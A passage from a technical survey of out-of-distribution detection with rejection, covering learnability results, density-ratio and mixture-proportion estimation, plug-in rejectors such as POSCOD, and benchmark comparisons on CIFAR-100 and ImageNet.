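(1 − π) × error rate on known inputs + π × error rate on novel inputs,

which is a straight line in π. If the learner is to approach the lowest possible error rate at every π, that lowest rate must also follow a straight line. Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition.

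The rule can be impossible to learn without novel examples when known and novel inputs overlap. Suppose there is one known class and novel inputs look exactly like it. Let π be the share of inputs that are novel. The best rule accepts everything when π is below 0.5, with an error rate of π, and rejects everything when π is above 0.5, with an error rate of 1 − π. As π goes from 0 to 1, the lowest error rate therefore rises to 0.5 and falls back to zero, and no single rule achieves it for every π.

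The problem that Franc and colleagues study avoids this difficulty because its objective doesn't contain π. It is still unlearnable because q is unknown, as the two clinics show. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) extended the theory to common measures of detector performance and again found impossibility theorems.

Some restricted versions of the problem are learnable. Fang and colleagues give an exact condition for learnability when there are only finitely many possible known distributions and the inputs lie in a bounded region. For each known distribution, a single rule must come close to the lowest error rate on known inputs and on novel ones, whichever novel distribution is paired with that known distribution. The example of the two clinics does not meet this condition.

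They also consider all pairs of distributions that do not overlap. In this case, standard neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A learner can then, in principle, memorise the known inputs and reject everything else. Digital photographs of a fixed size meet this condition, but there are far too many of them for memorisation to be useful.

### Guarantees that depend on the distribution

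Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a more optimistic answer by changing the guarantee required of the learner. Uniform learnability requires a single sample size that is enough for every distribution the assumptions allow. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm can draw more examples for harder distributions, as long as it eventually stops and meets the chosen accuracy.

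Their main results cover cases where known and novel inputs never overlap, so a perfect detector always exists. Their basic method accepts an input only if no novel distribution consistent with the assumptions and the training sample could have produced it. This method never accepts a novel input, but it may reject too many known ones.

| Assumption in addition to no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
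|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than a given distance τ | Yes | If the known region has a limited diameter |
| A known or novel density that changes gradually | Yes | If the known region has a limited diameter |
| A convex known region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| A convex known region and a known distribution with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

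The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect rule exists within a class simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. The counterexample uses rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. If known inputs are spread evenly over the interval and all novel inputs fall on a single point, a learner cannot tell from the known inputs where that point is. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that no learner can guarantee an expected error rate below π(1 − π) for every pair that does not overlap. At π = 0.2 this bound is 16%, even though a perfect rule exists for each pair.

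A gap solves the problem because every input within τ of a known training example must also be known. The learner can accept everything within that distance and reject the rest. For example, suppose known inputs lie in an interval of length 1 and τ is 0.1. If we divide the interval into ten pieces of length 0.1, one training example in a piece is enough for the learner to accept the whole piece. With 1,000 training examples, the learner wrongly rejects less than 0.4% of known inputs on average, whatever their distribution within the interval. If each input instead consists of 20 such measurements, we would need at least 10²⁰ pieces for the same argument, so the guarantee is of little use.

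A density that changes gradually has a similar effect, since it limits how much of one distribution can lie right beside the other. Convexity lets the learner accept the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. But if 99% of known inputs lie on the edge of a disc and 1% inside it, the hull of any finite sample contains at most about 1% of known inputs. Requiring a density rules out this case, because the edge has no area.

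These assumptions remove most of the difficulty of the joint problem. Without overlap, g(x) is zero for known inputs and infinite for novel ones. The optimal rule rejects everything outside the known region and applies a threshold on r(x) inside it, so there is no multiple of g(x) to choose. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such properties may explain why detectors do well on standard tests. They may not hold for a skin classifier, where an unlisted disease can look just like eczema.

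### A stand-in for novel inputs

Another option is to pick a reference distribution u(x) and use it in place of q(x). The density ratio is then u(x)/p(x), which we can estimate from known data alone. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) turns this into an ordinary classification problem by drawing artificial inputs from u and training a classifier to separate them from the known examples.

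The known examples get a total weight of 1/(1 + ρ) and the artificial ones ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is a number the designer chooses. The best classifier then marks x as normal when the stand-in density ratio u(x)/p(x) is below 1/ρ. This rule is the Neyman-Pearson test for novel inputs that come from u. Steinwart and colleagues stress that the designer's choice of u and ρ defines what counts as an anomaly.

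Many methods assume a distribution for novel inputs without stating it. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) point out in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that rejecting inputs wherever p(x) is low amounts to assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly over the known region. Such methods can do arbitrarily badly if novel inputs are far from evenly spread and overlap heavily with the known ones.

Whether novel inputs are "evenly spread" depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose skin lesions range from 1 to 100 millimetres across. A novel lesion is as likely to be near 2 millimetres wide as near 50 if novel lesions are spread evenly by width, but 25 times as likely if they are spread evenly by the logarithm of width. Changing the scale therefore changes which known lesions look as if they might be novel.

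A stand-in can also mislead a designer about error rates. In the four-cell example, suppose the designer assumes that each cell contains a quarter of the novel inputs. Accepting 80% of known inputs would then seem to require accepting at least half of the novel ones, so a 20% ceiling on accepted novel inputs would look impossible, although the real distribution allows it. The designer can also underestimate the error rate. If 60% of novel inputs were really in cell 1 and 25% in cell 2, a rejector that accepted those two cells would let in 85% of novel inputs instead of the predicted 50%.

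### What an unlabelled mixture adds

A clinic can record the photographs it receives in use without knowing which ones show unlisted diseases. If a share π of this unlabelled mixture is novel, its density is m(x) = (1 − π) p(x) + π q(x). Dividing by p(x) gives

m(x)/p(x) = 1 − π + π g(x).

The left side compares two samples the designer has. It rises with g(x) as long as π is above zero, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the best test of known inputs against the mixture is also the best test of known inputs against novel ones, at the same false-alarm rate. The designer doesn't need to know π or assume anything about the shape of q.

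The mixture solves the problem of the two clinics because it differs between them. If 20% of photographs are novel, arms make up 60% of the mixture in the arm clinic and 40% in the leg clinic. A mixture can also reveal novel inputs that resemble common known ones. A single case of an unlisted disease that looks like eczema would go unnoticed, but many cases would make eczema-like photographs more common than expected from the known data.

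The joint rule needs more than a ranking, because it adds g(x) to r(x). Solving for g(x) gives

g(x) = [m(x)/p(x) − (1 − π)] / π.

The subtracted constant only shifts the threshold, but dividing by π changes the weight on novelty. A designer who has fixed the multiple of g(x) must therefore estimate both π and the ratio.

The rule is difficult to learn when novel inputs make up a small share, π, of the mixture. Blanchard and colleagues show that a shortfall in separating known inputs from the mixture can become 1/π times as large when separating known inputs from novel ones. At π = 0.01, a shortfall of 0.1 percentage points could cause a test to miss 10 percentage points more of the novel inputs than the best test would.

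If π is zero, the mixture contains no information about q. One proposed remedy is to add a small number of evenly spread artificial inputs to the mixture. If the mixture also contains real novel inputs, they outweigh the artificial ones when the sample is large enough. If there are none, the method in effect uses a uniform distribution in place of q.

### When the share of novel inputs is identifiable

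Even perfect knowledge of p(x) and m(x) may not determine π. Suppose half of the known photographs look like eczema and half like psoriasis, while 20% of the mixture looks like neither. The mixture can be split in two ways:

| Appearance | Known inputs | Mixture | Novel inputs if π = 0.2 | Novel inputs if π = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like eczema | 50% | 40% | 0% | 25% |
| Like psoriasis | 50% | 40% | 0% | 25% |
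| Like neither | 0% | 20% | 100% | 50% |

Both splits reproduce the mixture exactly, but they can require opposite decisions. Assume that the classifier is always right on known inputs, that rejecting a known input incurs a loss of 0.2, and that labelling a novel input incurs a loss 1 greater than rejecting it. The system should then accept a photograph that looks like eczema if π = 0.2, where its novelty odds are zero, and reject it if π = 0.4, where they are one in three.

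Blanchard and colleagues choose between the splits by requiring a proper novelty distribution, meaning a novel distribution that contains no portion of the known one. In the table, half of the novel distribution at π = 0.4 is a copy of the known distribution, so only the split with π = 0.2 qualifies. Whenever the mixture differs from the known distribution, exactly one split meets the condition, the one with the smallest possible π.

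The condition requires the density ratio g(x) to come arbitrarily close to zero somewhere among the known inputs. The share is then 1 minus the lowest value of m(x)/p(x), which is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in the table. This requirement is much weaker than forbidding overlap, because unlisted diseases may often look like eczema, provided they almost never look like some other kind of known input. Franc and colleagues, whose method also relies on the condition, consider it practical and typically satisfied.

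The four cells violate the condition slightly, because g(x) is never below 0.1. If the true π is 0.2, a designer who relies on the condition would calculate π as 0.18 even with unlimited data, and would calculate the density ratio as (g(x) − 0.1)/0.9. The designer could still produce any of the optimal rules by adjusting the multiple and the threshold, but would misjudge the novel acceptance rate. At a known acceptance rate of 80%, a rejector that seemed to accept 20% of novel inputs would actually accept 26%.

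With finite samples, Blanchard and colleagues can bound π from below without assumptions about the distributions. For example, suppose a detector rejects 5% of known inputs and 20% of the mixture. π would be smallest if the detector rejected every novel input, so it must be at least 0.15/0.95, or about 16%, before allowing for sampling error.

They also prove that no useful upper bound on π holds for all distributions, except when the number of possible inputs is finite. Novel inputs can be so hard to distinguish from known ones that a given sample does not reveal them. This is a safety problem because underestimating π makes the cost-based rule accept too many inputs. Their estimate of the proper share converges to the true value as both samples grow, but no rate of convergence holds for every distribution.

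## How are plug-in estimators of the rule built?

A plug-in estimator puts estimates of r(x) and g(x) into the formula for the optimal rule and treats them as exact. Any classifier trained on labelled inputs from the known classes gives a usable estimate of r(x), so the published methods differ mainly in how they estimate g(x). The estimate of g(x) must have the right magnitude as well as rank inputs by novelty, because the rule adds the two terms.

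### Estimating the conditional risk

Engineers usually train a classifier by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. This average is lowest when the reported probabilities equal the true ones, so 1 minus the softmax confidence is a natural estimate of r(x).

Trained networks are often overconfident, though. Input D in the cost example has r(x) = 0.15 and novelty odds of 0.1, so its score of 0.25 is above the threshold of 0.2. If the network's confidence is 0.95 instead of 0.85, the estimated score is 0.15, and the system wrongly accepts the input.

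Overconfidence does less harm when the rejector uses confidence alone, because the designer can compensate by moving the threshold, as long as the inputs are ranked correctly. When the rejector adds a novelty term to the confidence term, overconfidence also changes the balance between ambiguity and novelty, and moving the threshold cannot correct that. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out inputs from known classes. These are the right data because r(x) is conditional on the input being known.

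*Know When to Abstain* favours the gap between the two largest logits, partly because temperature scaling does not change how that gap ranks inputs. This advantage disappears when the gap is added to another score, because doubling every logit doubles the gap and therefore its weight relative to the other score.

### The black-box rule

Narasimhan and colleagues propose a first construction that needs only known inputs for training and works with any existing confidence score and any existing novelty score. They call it black-box for that reason. Let s(x) be a novelty score that is higher for more familiar inputs. The rule takes s(x) as an estimate of p(x)/q(x), which is 1/g(x), and rejects when

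(1 − c_in − c_out) r̂(x) + c_out / s(x) > c_in,

where r̂(x) is 1 minus the softmax confidence. If both estimates are exact, this is the optimal rule. But known inputs alone contain no information about q(x), so an off-the-shelf score can at best put inputs in the right order.

One score used for the novelty term is the sum of the absolute values of a network's features, which tends to be lower for novel inputs. If it is 400 for a typical known input and 250 for a typical novel one, the reciprocals are 0.0025 and 0.004. The novelty term then hardly differs between the two inputs, and the rule is almost the same as a confidence threshold. Dividing every feature by 100 and multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged but raises the reciprocals to 0.25 and 0.4, so novelty can now outweigh confidence. The balance between the two terms therefore depends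 on the arbitrary scale of the features.

This seems to happen in practice. Li and colleagues, who proposed the rule with two cutoffs, tested the black-box rule with this score on a classifier that recognizes 100 kinds of object. Its F1 score matched that of confidence alone to two decimal places, whether or not the novel images resembled the known ones. In tests by Narasimhan and colleagues on a different network, the same rule and score behaved quite differently from confidence alone.

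The reciprocal also requires a positive score, but many novelty scores, such as the largest logit, can be negative. A score of 0.1 indicates a more familiar input than a score of −0.1. Their novelty terms are 10 and −10, so the formula treats the more familiar input as far more novel.

A designer with some novel examples could calibrate the score by measuring how much more common each range of scores is among novel inputs than among known ones. That would turn the score into a real density ratio, but the method would then require novel data as well as known data.

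### A density ratio from a classifier

The second construction learns the ratio from an unlabelled mixture of known and novel inputs. It works because a classifier trained to tell two samples apart also estimates the ratio of their densities. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives an example with two possible inputs. The first distribution gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the second gives each 0.5. If the samples are equally large, the best classifier assigns the first input to the first distribution with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 3/8. The odds are then 3 to 5, which is the density ratio 0.3/0.5. If one sample is twice as large as the other, the engineer has to correct the odds by a factor of two.

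Narasimhan and colleagues train two sets of outputs by minimising the sum of three averages:

- the cross-entropy of the class labels on known inputs
- a binary loss on known inputs, which is low when a second output, the rejection score, is high
- a binary loss on the unlabelled mixture, which is low when the rejection score is low.

This loss is called decoupled because its first average involves only the class scores and the other two involve only the rejection score. The class and rejection scores can still use the same features.

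Each average gives its sample a total weight of one, so sample sizes don't matter. The best rejection score is the logarithm of p(x)/m(x), where m(x) is again the density of the mixture. Reversing the score's sign and taking the exponential gives the ratio v(x) = m(x)/p(x).

Because the mixture contains known inputs too, v(x) still needs the correction derived earlier. If k is the known share of the mixture,

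g(x) = (v(x) − k) / (1 − k).

Suppose v(x) = 0.95 and k = 0.9. Then g(x) = (0.95 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. If the designer estimates k as 0.92, g(x) becomes 0.03/0.08 = 0.375, which is a quarter too low. Overestimating v(x) by the same 0.02 has a larger effect, raising g(x) from 0.5 to 0.7. When nine tenths of the mixture is known, the correction divides by 0.1 and so multiplies errors in v(x) by ten.

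The multiplication matters less if the mixture has the same proportions as the deployment population and the designer has set costs. In that case π = 1 − k, and the novelty odds simplify to

o(x) = π g(x)/(1 − π) = v(x)/k − 1.

The division by 1 − k has cancelled. In the example, the odds are 0.056 with the correct k and 0.033 with the wrong one, a difference that can still change a decision. An input with r(x) = 0.15 scores 0.206 with the correct k and 0.183 with the wrong one. If the rejection cost is 0.2, the system should reject this input, but with the wrong k it would accept it.

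Some versions of the problem need no correction. Katz-Samuels and colleagues, who introduced this kind of training on deployment data in 2022, fix the share of known inputs that the system may reject. With that share fixed, minimising acceptance on the mixture also minimises it on novel inputs, in line with the result by Blanchard and colleagues. Narasimhan and colleagues cannot skip the correction because they limit the total number of rejections instead.

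The engineer trains the network only once, then builds a rejector for each of many values of the multiplier λ and keeps the best one that meets the budget. The calculation requires the share of deployment inputs that come from known classes, which Narasimhan and colleagues assume a company can estimate by inspecting logged inputs.

### Estimating the known share

To estimate k, Narasimhan and colleagues average v(x) over a set of certified inputs, which are known inputs that no novel input resembles. For these inputs, g(x) = 0 and v(x) = k. They suggest choosing clear examples, such as photographs that plainly show a cat or a dog, or taking a random sample of known inputs. In their experiments, they use a random 5% of the known test images.

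A random sample can fail badly. The average of v(x) over known inputs is

∫ p(x) [m(x)/p(x)] dx = ∫ m(x) dx,

taken over the region where known inputs occur. If every novel input falls in that region, the integral covers the whole mixture and equals 1, whatever the true value of k. The four-cell example shows this for k = 0.8:

| Cell | Share of known inputs | g(x) | v(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
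| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 12 | 3.20 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the second, is 1. An estimate of exactly 1 makes the correction divide by zero, and an estimate near 1 produces extreme values. With an estimate of 0.99, the corrected density ratio is −17 for cell 1 and 221 for cell 4. With 1.01, it is 19 for cell 1 and −219 for cell 4. This reverses the order, so the system would reject the most familiar inputs first.

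The method works if novel inputs rarely look like known ones. With no overlap, v(x) equals k for every known input, so any sample of known inputs averages to k. The average over a small sample can also be closer to k by chance. For example, it is about 0.88 if the sample contains nothing from cell 4. Some of the novel images in the experiments, such as house numbers and textures, don't look much like the known ones, so the overlap may have been small there. The method would work less well for a clinic whose unlisted diseases look like eczema.

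Choosing the certified inputs by hand is safer, provided the designer picks inputs that novel classes are unlikely to produce. In the four-cell example, a set taken entirely from cell 1 gives an estimate of 0.82. Even a textbook photograph of eczema is a poor choice if an unlisted disease looks just like it.

Another method, best-bin estimation, uses the lowest ratio instead of the average. Garg and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses it. Here it would start with a score that is high for familiar inputs. For each cutoff on that score, the engineer divides the fraction of the mixture above the cutoff by the fraction of known inputs above it, and takes the smallest result as the estimate of k. In the four cells, 41% of the mixture and 50% of known inputs are in cell 1, which gives 0.82 again. Adding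 cell 2 raises the ratio to 0.84. The estimate is exact if some cutoff excludes every novel input but not every known one. When few examples are above a cutoff, the ratios are noisy, and the smallest of many noisy ratios tends to be too small.

Best-bin estimation still relies on the proper novelty condition of Blanchard and colleagues. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that most existing methods assume this condition or a stricter one, and that the condition can fail in practice. The paper proves that the share can also be identified under other assumptions involving conditional independence.

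### One loss with a reject class

Narasimhan and colleagues also describe a coupled loss, which adds "reject" to the list of labels and trains one set of outputs. Each known input counts once under its true label and again, with weight 1 − c_in, under the reject label. Each novel input counts under the reject label with weight c_out. The system rejects when the reject label gets the highest probability.

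At the minimum of this loss, the probability of each class at x is proportional to its true probability among known inputs, and the probability of rejection is proportional to 1 − c_in + c_out g(x). The system therefore rejects when

r(x) + c_out g(x) > c_in.

This rule is optimal when a label error has weight 1, but the rest of the paper gives a label error the weight 1 − c_in − c_out. The weights c_in = 9/59 and c_out = 5/59, which match the costs for inputs A to D, would give this rule a threshold of 0.15 instead of 0.2. The system would then wrongly reject an input with r(x) = 0.17 and no chance of being novel. An engineer can avoid this by setting c_in to the rejection cost of 0.2 and c_out to the multiple of g(x), which is 1/9.

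The coupled loss includes the costs in training, so a hospital that changes its costs must retrain the network. With the decoupled loss, it only has to recompute a sum.

### POSCOD and the corrected sigmoid

POSCOD ("plugin estimate of the optimal SCOD strategy"), a 2024 method from Franc and colleagues, also uses labelled known inputs and an unlabelled mixture. But it estimates the share of novel inputs while learning the density ratio, so it needs no certified inputs.

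The engineer first trains a classifier on the known inputs and computes r̂(x) from its probabilities. The next step is to pool the known inputs with the mixture and train a second classifier to tell which sample each input came from. If the samples are equally large, the probability that x came from the known sample is

1 / (1 + v(x)) = 1 / (1 + k + (1 − k) g(x)).

Suppose a network's features follow a normal distribution among known inputs and another among novel ones, with different averages but the same spread and correlations. The logarithm of g(x) is then a linear function of the features. Writing ℓ(x) for a linear function with adjustable weights, this probability has the form

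1 / (1 + a + exp(ℓ(x))),

which Franc and colleagues call the corrected sigmoid. The ordinary sigmoid, used in logistic regression, has a = 0.

The ordinary sigmoid has the wrong shape for a mixture that contains known inputs, because it keeps rising towards 1 as ℓ(x) falls. If k = 0.9, an input that cannot be novel is 0.9 times as common in the mixture as in the known sample, so the probability that it came from the known sample is 1/1.9, or about 0.53. No input can have a higher probability. The corrected sigmoid levels off at 1/(1 + a), which is the correct maximum when a = k.

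This criticism applies to a linear function of fixed features. A flexible network could learn a rejection score that levels off by itself, and an ordinary sigmoid would then give the right probabilities, though k would still have to be estimated separately. The correction matters in Franc and colleagues' ImageNet experiments because they train only the last layer.

If the known and unlabelled samples are the same size, the fitted value of a is the estimate of k, and 1 − a is the estimated novel share of the mixture. If the sizes differ, the engineer estimates k by multiplying a by the number of known examples and dividing by the number of unlabelled ones. With 10,000 known and 20,000 unlabelled examples, a fitted value of 1.8 gives k = 0.9 and a novel share of 0.1.

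The engineer then computes ĝ(x), multiplies it by the factor w t/(1 − w) derived earlier, and adds the result to r̂(x). Here t is the lowest acceptance rate allowed for known inputs, and w is the weight on accepting novel inputs. Franc and colleagues leave out the constant k/(1 − k) that the correction subtracts from every density ratio, because it only shifts the threshold. Finally, the engineer scores known inputs and chooses the threshold that accepts a fraction t of them.

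Setting the threshold this way limits the effect of a wrong estimate of k. The system still accepts the intended share of known inputs, but it gives novelty the wrong weight. If the true novel share is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.08, the weight is 25% too large. The mixture must contain the same kinds of novel input as deployment, but not in the same share, since the share only sets the scale of ĝ(x).

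The published algorithm sets the threshold using the same inputs from known classes that train the classifier. Networks are usually more confident on their training examples than on new ones, so r̂(x) will tend to be too low on those examples and the threshold too strict. The system would then accept fewer new inputs from known classes than intended. Setting the threshold on known-class inputs held back from training avoids the problem.

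Franc and colleagues point out that the features need not be normally distributed, as long as the corrected sigmoid fits the probabilities well, and they recommend checking the fit on each dataset. When few inputs lie near the flat part of the curve, its estimated height depends heavily on the assumed shape, and so does the estimate of k.

*Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) also estimates the unknown share and the density ratio together, but with a more flexible model of the ratio. Under the paper's assumptions, the estimated share converges to the true value as the samples grow, and its error approaches a normal distribution. A designer could in principle use this to calculate a margin of error for the share. This stronger guarantee depends on the model being right, because Blanchard and colleagues had shown that no rate of convergence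 holds for every distribution.

### Other density ratios

*Know When to Abstain* gives two ways to estimate the likelihood ratio between correct and wrong predictions. One computes the average features of each class separately for training examples that the classifier labels correctly and those it mislabels, then compares the input's Mahalanobis distances from the two sets of averages. If the features of both groups are normally distributed, the difference between the distances ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

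The other version averages the logarithms of a point's distances to the nearest 25 to 50 examples in each group, then compares the averages. In d dimensions, the density near a point falls with the d-th power of the distance to its neighbours, so the log-likelihood ratio is about d times the difference in average log distances. This score is therefore also wrongly scaled, and for a network with 500 features it is about 500 times too small. The error does not affect rankings by this score alone, but it does affect sums that combine it with other scores.

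The paper justifies adding two scores on the grounds that a sum of log ratios is the logarithm of a product. That product is the correct ratio only if the densities also combine as a product, for instance because the two scores provide independent evidence. Feature distances and logits are computed from the same features, so a plain sum may count some evidence twice.

Some methods use density ratios to reject ambiguous inputs. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) compares the real data distribution with an idealised one on which the classifier would do well, and rejects inputs that are much rarer in the idealised distribution. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) explains that this recovers Chow's rule when the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference between distributions, is used to keep the idealised distribution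 close to the real one. These ratios estimate ambiguity, not novelty, so they cannot replace g(x). Like the plug-in estimate of r(x), the 2024 method depends on the classifier's estimated class probabilities.

### How estimation errors raise the cost

A plug-in rule is nearly optimal if its estimates are accurate enough. For each input, it either outputs a label or rejects, choosing the action with the lowest estimated loss. If every action's estimated loss is within δ of its true loss, the chosen action's true loss is at most 2δ higher than the best action's, because the estimate may be up to δ too low for the chosen action and up to δ too high for the best one.

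Averaging over inputs gives the form of the bound that Narasimhan and colleagues proved. The expected cost exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times the sum of the average error in the class probabilities and the average error in the probability that an input is known. This last probability is for a population that is half known and half novel, where it equals 1/(1 + g(x)).

The printed constants in the bound are unreliable. In the July 2023 version, Narasimhan and colleagues sum the second error over all labels, although that error does not depend on the label. The proof in the 2024 version omits a factor of two when it rewrites the costs as averages over the half-and-half population. Neither mistake changes the form of the bound.

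Errors in g(x) matter most when an input could plausibly be either known or novel. Estimating a density ratio of 0.5 as 0.375 changes the probability of being known from 0.67 to 0.73. The same 25% underestimate of a ratio of 50 changes the probability only from 0.020 to 0.026.

The bound guarantees little for an uncalibrated black-box score, which can rank all inputs perfectly and still give probabilities that are far off. A score of 250, read as p(x)/q(x), implies that the input is known with probability 0.996. If the input is almost certainly novel, that probability is off by nearly 1.

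For the loss-based method, Narasimhan and colleagues bound each of these average errors by a constant times the square root of the excess training loss, which is the gap between the loss achieved and the lowest possible one. Halving the bound therefore requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter.

This result assumes a clean sample of novel inputs. With an unlabelled mixture, a low binary loss guarantees only a good estimate of v(x). The designer still has to estimate k and apply the correction, which magnifies errors.

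## How well do the plug-in estimators perform?

Plug-in estimators have beaten softmax confidence by wide margins in some image tests and lost to it in others. The theory assumes exact values of r(x) and g(x), but plug-in rules use estimates, so a test result depends on both the form of the rule and the quality of the estimates. Most published comparisons change both at once.

### What the tests measure

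Each study plots a measure of error as the rejector accepts more or fewer inputs, then reports the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better.

- Narasimhan and colleagues plot the average penalty per accepted input against the share of inputs rejected. In their main tests the penalty is 0.25 for a mislabelled known input and 0.75 for a novel one.
- Franc and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, plot a weighted sum of selective risk and novel acceptance rate against the known acceptance rate. The two weights are usually equal.
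- Li and colleagues, who proposed the rule with two cutoffs, plot the share of accepted inputs with wrong labels against the known acceptance rate, and count every accepted novel input as wrong.

The first and third measures get worse if the test set contains more novel images, even if the rejector stays the same. The second does not, because it uses separate rates for known and novel inputs.

### The first tests

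Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 56-layer network, ResNet-56, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested it on equal numbers of known and novel images. They tried the black-box rule with the two novelty scores that Xia and Bouganis had used in SIRC: the size of the feature values (the L1 norm) and the part of the features outside the usual directions of variation (the residual). They also tested the loss-based estimator. These are the results in the July 2023 version of the paper, with random web images as the novel part of the unlabelled mixture:

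| Novel test images | Confidence | SIRC, residual | Black-box, L1 norm | Black-box, residual | Loss-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 0.289 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.308 | 0.305 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.325 | 0.289 | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.243 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.392 | 0.387 | 0.294 | 0.296 | 0.187 |
| Texture | 0.350 | 0.355 | 0.241 | 0.461 | 0.249 |

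On SVHN, the black-box rule with the residual score has an area more than a third smaller than that of confidence. On Texture, the same rule does much worse than confidence, and probably worse than chance. If images were rejected at random, half of the accepted ones would still be novel, so the average penalty would be 0.375 plus an eighth of the classifier's error rate. Random rejection would do as badly as the rule's 0.461 only if the classifier mislabeled 69% of known images.

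SIRC used the same residual score on Texture and got 0.355, almost the same as confidence. Its formula limits the influence of the novelty score, which protects it from a bad score but also reduces what it gains from a good one, as on SVHN.

The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where the tests used a larger pre-trained network and eight sets of novel images. The residual version of the black-box rule had the lowest area on five of the eight sets. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, its area was 0.145, compared with 0.241 for confidence. It did worse than confidence on ImageNet-O, where the areas were 0.378 and 0.325. The L1-norm version was worse than confidence on all eight sets, although it had beaten confidence on every set in the CIFAR-100 tests.

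The formula was the same in both experiments, so its form cannot explain the reversal. A more likely cause is the arbitrary scale of the L1 norm, which differs between networks.

### When the training novelty is the wrong kind

The novel images in the loss-based estimator's training mixture may not resemble those it is later given. Narasimhan and colleagues examined this mismatch by drawing the mixture's novel images from either random web images or the Open Images collection, then testing on the five sets in the table. The loss-based estimator had the lowest area in three of the ten comparisons, and a black-box rule, which uses no novel images in training, had the lowest area in the other seven.

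In a second experiment, the novel examples for training and testing came from the same dataset. The loss-based estimator then had the lowest area on five of seven datasets. On SVHN, its advantage over confidence grew from 0.029 to 0.092.

The two experiments also differed in their mixtures, which contained 90% novel images in the first and 10% in the second. Having so few novel images should make the density ratio harder to learn, so the match in kind is the more likely reason for the improvement, but the experiments do not separate the two effects.

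Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Confidence does not use the mixture, so changing the mixture should not affect it, but its area on the resized LSUN images was 0.392 when the mixture contained random web images and 0.291 when it contained Open Images. Retraining the network or drawing a new test sample could cause this change, which is as large as many of the gaps between methods. Comparisons within one row of the table are therefore safer than comparisons between experiments.

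### POSCOD on ImageNet

POSCOD, the method that estimates the share of novel inputs along with the density ratio, has the most impressive results. Franc and colleagues tested it with a standard 50-layer ImageNet classifier on five sets of novel images. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories outside the 1,000 known ones. NINCO is a smaller set chosen to be difficult. For example, a marbled newt counts as novel although the common newt is a known class. The other three show plants, textures and assorted objects.

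| Novel test images | Confidence | POSCOD's ratio alone | SIRC with the same ratio | POSCOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.47 | 14.25 | 14.27 | 6.37 |
| NINCO | 13.59 | 16.67 | 12.67 | 7.44 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 9.35 | 12.70 | 8.02 | 4.16 |
| Textures | 12.15 | 13.19 | 10.50 | 4.38 |
| OpenImage-O (objects) | 11.05 | 15.65 | 9.75 | 6.48 |

These areas are percentages, with selective risk and novel acceptance weighted equally. The ratio alone does worse than confidence on four of the five sets because it contains little information about label errors. The sum of the two does much better than either alone.

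However, the comparison with confidence is not a fair test of the rule. POSCOD learned its ratio from a mixture that included images from the same novel dataset as the test images, while confidence did not use any such images. Franc and colleagues used half of the images in each of the five sets for training and the other half for testing. A clinic could match these conditions only if the unlisted diseases in its recorded cases were the same ones it would see in future.

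This help matters a lot because most of the area for confidence comes from poor novelty detection. When the weights are equal and the ranking is fixed, the area is half of the average selective risk plus half of 1 − AUROC. For confidence on SSB-hard, the average selective risk is about 7% and the AUROC is about 72%, so the two terms are 3.5 and 14. A perfect novelty detector would remove the 14 even if the estimate of r(x) did not improve. POSCOD's area of 4.16 on iNaturalist is already close to the 3.5 that would remain.

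### How much is due to the form of the rule?

SIRC with the same ratio is a better comparison, since both rules then have the same information. On SSB-hard, POSCOD's area is 6.37 and SIRC's is 14.27, but SIRC's default settings ignore the costs. When Franc and colleagues tuned both rules on the test data, the areas fell to 5.88 for POSCOD and 8.63 for SIRC. With a ratio learned from clean novel examples instead of a mixture, SIRC's tuned area fell to 6.59 and POSCOD's stayed at 5.88. Most of the original gap therefore came from SIRC's default settings, and much of the rest from the estimated ratio.

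The sum did not always score best. On NINCO with the clean ratio, tuned SIRC was slightly ahead, at 6.61 against 6.67, a difference too small to mean much. SIRC had a clearer lead on iNaturalist, at 4.34 against 5.15, when Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from a mixture with an ordinary sigmoid instead of the corrected one. With that same ratio, the two tied at 7.22 on OpenImage-O.

The choice of sigmoid affects the two rules in opposite ways. Switching from the corrected to the ordinary sigmoid made the sum worse on all five sets and SIRC better on all five. A fairer comparison would give each rule the sigmoid that suits it:

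| Novel test images | Sum, corrected sigmoid | SIRC, ordinary sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 6.37 | 11.27 |
| NINCO | 7.44 | 9.28 |
| iNaturalist | 4.16 | 4.34 |
| Textures | 4.38 | 5.94 |
| OpenImage-O | 6.48 | 7.22 |

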